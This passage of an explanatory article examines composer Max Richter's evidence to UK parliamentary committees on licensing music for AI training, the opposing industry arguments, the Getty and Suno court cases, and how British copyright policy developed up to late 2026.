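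Richter's own career partly supports his claim that artists cannot feed their children without copyright. He largely credits *The Blue Notebooks*, an album nobody had commissioned, with letting him compose for a living, and no session fee could have done as much. But the claim goes too far. Vivaldi lived on salaries, commissions and performances, and Richter told Fiddy that he taught the piano and did session work in the years before *Memoryhouse*. Copyright adds a way to earn from music that nobody commissioned, as he did with *The Blue Notebooks*.

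Richter then points out that AI companies pay for researchers, coders, buildings, computers and server farms, none of which is any use without good training data. He asks why that data should be the one thing they get for nothing. In brackets, he explains "training data" as "music", a reminder that the industry's term covers things people made for another purpose.

In Richter's view, an opt-out fails because it leaves individual artists to police what he called "gigantic multibillion dollar tech companies" in a field that keeps changing. He told the committees he was sure that developers had already taken his work, along with everyone else's, but that he had no way to confirm it. By his account, opting out would come too late for existing models, and he could not check whether later ones had respected it.

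"Unfair" and "unworkable" are separate complaints. A good registry might answer the second, if it were cheap and developers had to consult it, but it would not answer the first. Richter would still have to act to keep a right he already had, and the companies that wanted his music would not have to do anything until he did.

Richter told MPs that British copyright law was excellent, "pretty settled" and working, but also that the wholesale taking of music had already happened. Both can be true if the law gives him the right to refuse but no way of knowing when somebody has ignored it. He therefore needs disclosure more than a new right.

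### How his four demands would work

Richter's scheme resembles the synchronisation licences that film-makers already buy for his music. He wants AI developers to ask permission first, pay for the training, and then pay again as the results earn money.

Richter cares about being asked for permission as well as being paid. When Cotonou asked whether the use of "Daylight" in films ever bothered him, he said it did and that he was cautious about allowing it. A composer who worries about which films use his music has reason to want a veto over AI training, even if the fee is good.

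The share of later income is the hardest part to carry over to AI. A film's producers can list every piece of music in it, with timings, and collecting societies use such lists to pay royalties. An AI model learns from a huge number of works, and the tracks it produces come with no such list. Richter told the committees that there should be a "verifiable, transparent value chain" from the training data to the outputs, and that the outputs are "derivative works", so any income from them should go back to the artists. He did not explain how anyone would measure how much a particular output drew on his work. Disclosure of the training data would show that a developer had used *Sleep*, but not how much *Sleep* had contributed to a given track. One alternative would be to pool the money and divide it by an agreed formula, though that would be much less precise than the chain he described.

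None of the government's options offered all of this. Option 1 came closest because it would have required a licence every time, but that requirement would not by itself have given artists a share of the income from outputs. Onwurah suggested to the panel's members that they wanted option 0 with stricter enforcement. Rogerson answered her but Richter did not, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted that option.

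### What he would accept

Richter wrote in the statement that he is not "anti-AI" in an absolute sense, and he told MPs that the benefits to medical and scientific research were obvious. He doubted that AI could "improve" creative work. He said nobody had argued that the human race had run out of ideas for music and needed to automate the job. But he called himself "not totally sceptical", only less persuaded about AI in creative work than in technical fields.

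Richter agreed when the MP James Frith asked whether different sectors should have different rules. He said that science, technology and the arts have "completely different economic models" and need different treatment. His answer is compatible with a copyright exception that covers medical research but not music, although he did not propose one. Such an exception would be difficult to write for a general-purpose model, which may train on both songs and scientific papers.

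He also said that he was not "a luddite who wants to stop clocks". His career supports this, from the synthesisers he built as a teenager to the ringtones of *24 Postcards in Full Colour*. "So much of my life is working with technology," he told Cotonou in an interview about *Hamnet* in which AI did not come up. He told the committees that he would not be "massively opposed" to opting into a system that paid properly, left copyright intact and showed both what developers had used and how they made money from it. He thought such an arrangement would also produce better AI systems in Britain.

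Lauren Sullivan, another of the MPs, asked about collective licensing, in which one body licenses many owners' works together and shares out the fees. Richter said that he was not opposed in principle and that musicians were used to it. He gave the example of the BBC, which pays for a blanket licence to broadcast a vast repertoire and doesn't have to ask each composer for permission. He said it would all depend on how such a scheme worked and how it valued the music.

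This is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position than he suggested. A blanket licence is convenient because composers do not approve each use, but he wants artists to be free to stay out of AI training altogether. The two are compatible if joining the scheme counts as opting in and composers can license broadcasts without also licensing training. Merali, sitting beside him, wanted collective licensing to be voluntary.

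When Richter was asked whether Britain could learn anything from the permissive rules in the United States, Japan and Singapore, he replied, "No, not from an artist's perspective."

Richter mostly left it to others to say what legal status AI outputs should have. British law gives some protection to works that a computer generates without a human author, and Frith asked whether that should continue. Richter called this a very complex question. He said that somebody would need a way to register and measure the outputs, and that as a composer he did not know how to do it. Later he suggested that the law might need extra categories for works derived from AI-generated material, but added that it was "a moving target". He had been much more definite earlier, when he called AI outputs derivative works, a claim about what their makers owe to artists like him. He seems not to have worked out what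 that claim would mean for the law.

### The silent album

The consultation closed on 25 February, three weeks after the hearing. That day, more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of near-silence recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. Its twelve track titles form a sentence when read in order. Seen & Unseen's *As creativity and AI battle, greed is the true enemy* gives the sentence as "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies".

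Seen & Unseen describes the target as new copyright laws, but these were still only proposals. The titles are blunter than anything in Richter's evidence, where the closest he came to "theft" was saying that developers had "hoovered up" his music. But they rest on the same reading of the law as his evidence, since ministers could only "legalise" such training if it was already illegal. The government said it was consulting because the law was uncertain.

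## The case against him, the evidence and what followed

Before giving evidence, Richter sat through the hearing's first panel and heard the case against him. Vinous Ali, speaking for the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 young companies, wanted nearly the opposite of what Richter wanted. James Smith, the chief executive of Human Native AI, agreed with Richter about licensing but was less interested in the past.

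### The technology witnesses

Ali preferred option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Ali argued that publicly available material on the internet is the largest source of data, and that models trained on more of it give more accurate and varied results. Ali said models learn from the millions or billions of examples they see, much as a university student does under rules against plagiarism, rather than copying and pasting from them. If a model did produce something that looked like a copy, Ali thought the owner should be able to sue over it.

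Ali also worried about cost. An owner might opt out after a start-up had collected its data, so the start-up would have to keep checking, which only large companies could afford. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times, on Richter's panel, was surprised to hear start-ups asking for a blanket exception. He said it would create a free-for-all for large companies from anywhere in the world, and that Britain would no longer be able to offer its data to firms that paid tax and employed people there.

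Smith's company, then less than a year old, ran a marketplace where AI developers could buy training data. He called the copying that had already happened the "original sin" and wanted to talk about what came next. He compared generative AI to Napster, the file-sharing service that came before legal music downloads. He had an obvious commercial interest in licensing, and he thought the best future models would train on licensed work because everybody already had the open web.

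Richter also wanted a licensing market, but one of Smith's proposals would have weakened the consent he asked for. Smith said that contracts had never mentioned AI training until about 18 months earlier, so a television company might have to go back to its writers, actors and musicians before it could license a programme. He suggested letting owners license a work once they had tried their best to contact everyone. A record company might then license *The Blue Notebooks* for training without having reached Tilda Swinton or all the string players.

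Richter told the MPs he hoped that past copying could "in some way be remedied". One remedy is payment. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim over pirated copies. But that settlement was about how Anthropic got the books, and it did not establish that training needs a licence.

### Copying or learning

Ali made the argument again in December 2025 to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Ali described training as "permission to learn on a machine-level scale" and asked for the research exception to cover commercial work too. Without that, Ali said, university researchers cannot turn their work into companies.

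Viscount Colville, who works in television, asked whether developers were not making copies to build their databases. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, who had made the learning argument more fully than Ali, acknowledged that the process involved "non-expressive copying" and said this was why people thought an exception was needed.

That concession matters more than the comparison with a student. British law treats storing a work electronically as copying it. A student who reads a score in a library makes no copy, but a developer has to make one. "Learning" may be a fair word for what happens next, but it doesn't settle whether Parliament should allow the copying. Lord Knight added that human learning is often not free either, because somebody has usually paid for the book, newspaper or television programme.

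It is harder to say whether the finished model also contains copies, and courts in London and Munich have disagreed. In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, over its image generator. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that any took place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that the model did not store Getty's pictures.

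Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, reports that the judge later let Getty appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications". Montagnon, in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, notes that the judge also made clear that she had not ruled on the claims Getty dropped. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cautions in its title that the appeal will leave some questions open.

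The Munich case is closer to Richter's work. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, sued the American company Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno's software makes whole songs from a short description. On 31 July 2026 the court found that Suno had infringed copyright both in training its model and in the model's output. The court held that the model contained the songs because users could get them back out, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It compared this to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still holds the song.

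The Freelance, a newsletter for journalists, says this ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The difference may come partly from the evidence, since the two courts examined different models. Neither ruling settles the question. The German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the Munich judgment is not yet final, though Suno admitted during the case to using "Forever Young" in development.

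### Would strict rules drive AI firms abroad?

Ali told the MPs that Britain was competing with more permissive countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, and that their creative industries were thriving too. Caroline Dinenage answered that American law was not settled. Rogerson agreed and added that Japan's exception did not cover models that compete with the works they trained on.

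American law on AI training is still unsettled. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, but that keeping pirated copies was not. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search service on 2,243 summaries from its competitor Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this the first American appeal ruling on AI training. But the court specified that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ali was right that American companies train on a great deal of unlicensed work, but the law is less certain than Ali made it sound.

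Sinclair cited to the Lords a study, commissioned by his association, that put the potential gain from an exception at 20 to 40 per cent of British AI investment, or £1 billion to £2 billion a year. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, describes the evidence as "limited and uncertain" and does not assume that reform would bring in significant investment.

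The Getty case is probably better evidence for Ali than the study. Stability AI is British but trained its model abroad, and the claims about training failed for that reason. An opt-in rule that covered only training in Britain could lead developers to train abroad and still leave Richter's music unprotected. The peer and film-maker Beeban Kidron had tried to prevent this with an amendment that also covered models trained in other countries. Ali objected that developers would then be unable to offer those models in Britain. The Munich court instead accepted jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States, applied American law and decided that the training was not fair use.

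Sinclair also argued that developers could not negotiate with the owner of every web page. Colville replied that television companies also find clearing rights complicated, but still have to do it. Sinclair's objection is reasonable for web pages, but the ownership of music rights is much more concentrated. Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control most commercially successful recordings, and collecting societies represent a great many composers. A developer could license a large part of the music people listen to with fairly few contracts. Composers outside those companies and societies would be harder to reach.

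### "Uncannily like me"

Richter told the MPs that it was "perfectly easy" to make music models produce a piece that "sounds uncannily like me", and that this would be impossible if they had not taken his work. The first claim is plausible, although he gave no example. The second goes too far, since a model could learn the style from the many other composers who now write slow string music over repeating chords, partly because of Richter's success.

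Even a close resemblance would not prove that the output infringed his copyright. Copyright protects the particular way composers express something, but not their style. Anybody may write a chain of suspensions for piano or put a high violin over a repeating bass. To win a case over an output, Richter would have to show that it had copied a substantial part of a particular piece, such as the melody of "On the Nature of Daylight". His record company would have to show that somebody had copied the recording itself, not just imitated it.

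But a developer can infringe copyright during training even if nothing the model produces is close enough to infringe. If the model's output resembles a recording, that is a clue that the recording was used in training, particularly if the output reproduces an oddity found only in that recording. GEMA had much stronger evidence against Suno, whose model could reproduce recognisable songs. Richter has not published a comparable test. Disclosure of the training data would be an easier way to settle whether his music was used.

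His statement that outputs are "derivative works" has the same problem. Some may be, if they contain recognisable parts of his music, but a shared style isn't enough. If it were, Richter would owe Steve Reich money for writing music in a similar style. (*Recomposed* uses Vivaldi's actual notes, but they were long out of copyright.) Richter may still be right that artists ought to share in the income from models trained on their work. He would need a contract or a new law to get that share, because existing copyright doesn't give him a claim on every piece in his style.

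His claim that "all music has already been hoovered up" is better supported than it sounds. In August 2024, answering a lawsuit from the big record companies, Suno told an American court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. In the same filing, it mentioned tens of millions of recordings. Richter's albums are widely available online, so Suno is unlikely to have missed them. But Suno's admission doesn't show what every other developer used.

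### Incomes, streaming and bland music

At the end of the hearing Richter said that the average British professional musician earned £30,000 and that over half earned £14,000 or less. He didn't name a source. The numbers resemble those in the 2023 Musicians' Census, a voluntary survey of nearly 6,000 people by the Musicians' Union and the charity Help Musicians, but he seems to have mixed up two groups:

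| | Richter | Musicians' Census |
|---|---|---|
| Average income from music | £30,000 | £20,700 for everyone; about £30,000 for those with no other income |
| Share on about £14,000 or less | Over half | 43 per cent |

So the average he gave was too high for musicians as a whole, and he also overstated the share on very low incomes. The census figures count only earnings from music, and about half of the respondents also had other work. His broader point, that most musicians have little room for a fall in income, still holds.

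He also said that the music business had an income of £7.6 billion "last year" and employed over 200,000 people. The trade body UK Music did publish figures of £7.6 billion and 216,000 jobs, but for 2023. The £7.6 billion was also gross value added, which is what the industry contributes to the economy after subtracting the goods and services it buys in, so total income would be higher.

None of these figures measures how AI has affected musicians. The best evidence on listening comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect AI-generated tracks. In November 2025 it reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 per cent of all new uploads. These tracks attracted about 0.5 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties, so genuine plays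 of AI music could have made up as little as 0.15 per cent of all streams. By January 2026 the AI-generated share of uploads had risen to 39 per cent.

Services usually divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so the direct loss to other musicians on Deezer was probably still small at the end of 2025. Deezer is much smaller than Spotify, though, and its detector will miss some tracks. Commissioned work may be a better place to look first for losses. A company that needs cheap background music for an advertisement can generate it instead of hiring a composer, and streaming figures won't include that lost job. Richter earned part of his living from commercials and television before *Memoryhouse*.

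CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, forecast in December 2024 that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. Its members collect royalties for those creators. The figure is a projection based on assumptions about market growth, so it is not evidence that Richter's fears have come true.

His prediction of a "vanilla-isation" of music is harder still to test. The nearest good experiment is about fiction. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers given ideas by an AI model produced stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike. Something similar could happen in music, especially if many producers start from the same few models. But most of the tracks arriving at Deezer have hardly any listeners, and music that few people hear does not change a culture much. Smith doubted that AI music would replace artists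 soon, because people look for human connection in what they hear.

### Universal and opt-in licensing

Universal owns both Decca and Deutsche Grammophon, so its deals with AI companies are a practical test of what Richter asked for. In 2024 Universal sued Udio, another company whose software generates songs. They settled in October 2025 and announced a licensed subscription service for 2026, in which users' creations would stay on Udio's platform. The companies said artists could choose whether to take part, and that those who did would earn money from training and from what users made.

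This is close to two of Richter's demands, payment for the training and a share of the later income. It also weakens the argument that only giant technology companies can afford licences, since Udio was a start-up. Ali told the Lords that such deals involve undisclosed sums that British start-ups have no chance of matching, and Udio's deal does not entirely refute that, because Udio is an American company with investors behind it. The secrecy is a problem for artists too. Richter wanted a "transparent value chain", and artists cannot check whether the share is fair without seeing how Universal and Udio divide the money.

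In October 2025, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, promised not to license models that used an artist's voice, or put an artist's existing songs into new ones, without that artist's agreement. This promise is useful to a singer but would do less for Richter, who writes mostly instrumental music and objects to the training itself. A model trained on *Sleep* might produce new music in the same manner without using a voice or a recognisable piece of his. Whether a label needs an artist's permission for that kind of training will often depend on the contract, and Smith had pointed out that few older contracts mention it.

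Developers would need separate permission for Richter's compositions, as filmmakers do. Richter does not seem to have said publicly whether he would join Udio's service.

### British law since the hearing

The two committees sent ministers a joint response to the consultation in February 2025. Much of the dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, where the Lords kept voting to make developers disclose their training data and the Commons kept removing the requirement. The Act passed on 19 June 2025 with a compromise that required further work from ministers. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the Act gave them nine months to report on the use of copyright works in AI. It also required an economic assessment, but it gave Richter no new right to refuse the use of his music and no way to find out who had used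 it.

The government published its report on 18 March 2026, after receiving 11,520 responses to the consultation. Most respondents had rejected the opt-out, and ministers no longer preferred it, but they did not choose an alternative. Fairhurst wrote, in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), that the government had "essentially binned all of its options". Ministers said they would gather more evidence, work with industry on best practice for transparency, and leave the licensing market alone for now. They also proposed to remove copyright protection from works that a computer generates without a human author. Richter had found the question of protecting such works too complex to answer at the hearing.

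There is no good reason to credit Richter with the defeat of the opt-out, which he had called unfair and unworkable. Thousands of people had written in, many using template letters, and peers had delayed a government bill over the issue. When Dinenage looked back on the campaign in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), the star critics she named were Elton John and Paul McCartney.

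Campaigners have kept asking for the disclosure Richter wanted. A petition by Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for developers to be legally required to disclose which protected works they used. It passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, enough to require a government reply. The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering such a requirement and would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work. That month Barbara Keeley, who had chaired the Lords hearing with Ali, appealed to the new prime minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026).

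As of December 2026, the basic rules are still those Richter called "pretty settled". The text and data mining exception still covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies his music in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. If it trains the model abroad, he may have no claim in a British court. In either case, the company does not have to tell him it used his music.

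On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, in a letter published by UK Parliament. She asked when the government would finish its review of how creators can control their work online, and what it was doing to help smaller artists with collective licensing. She also asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after departments were reorganised.
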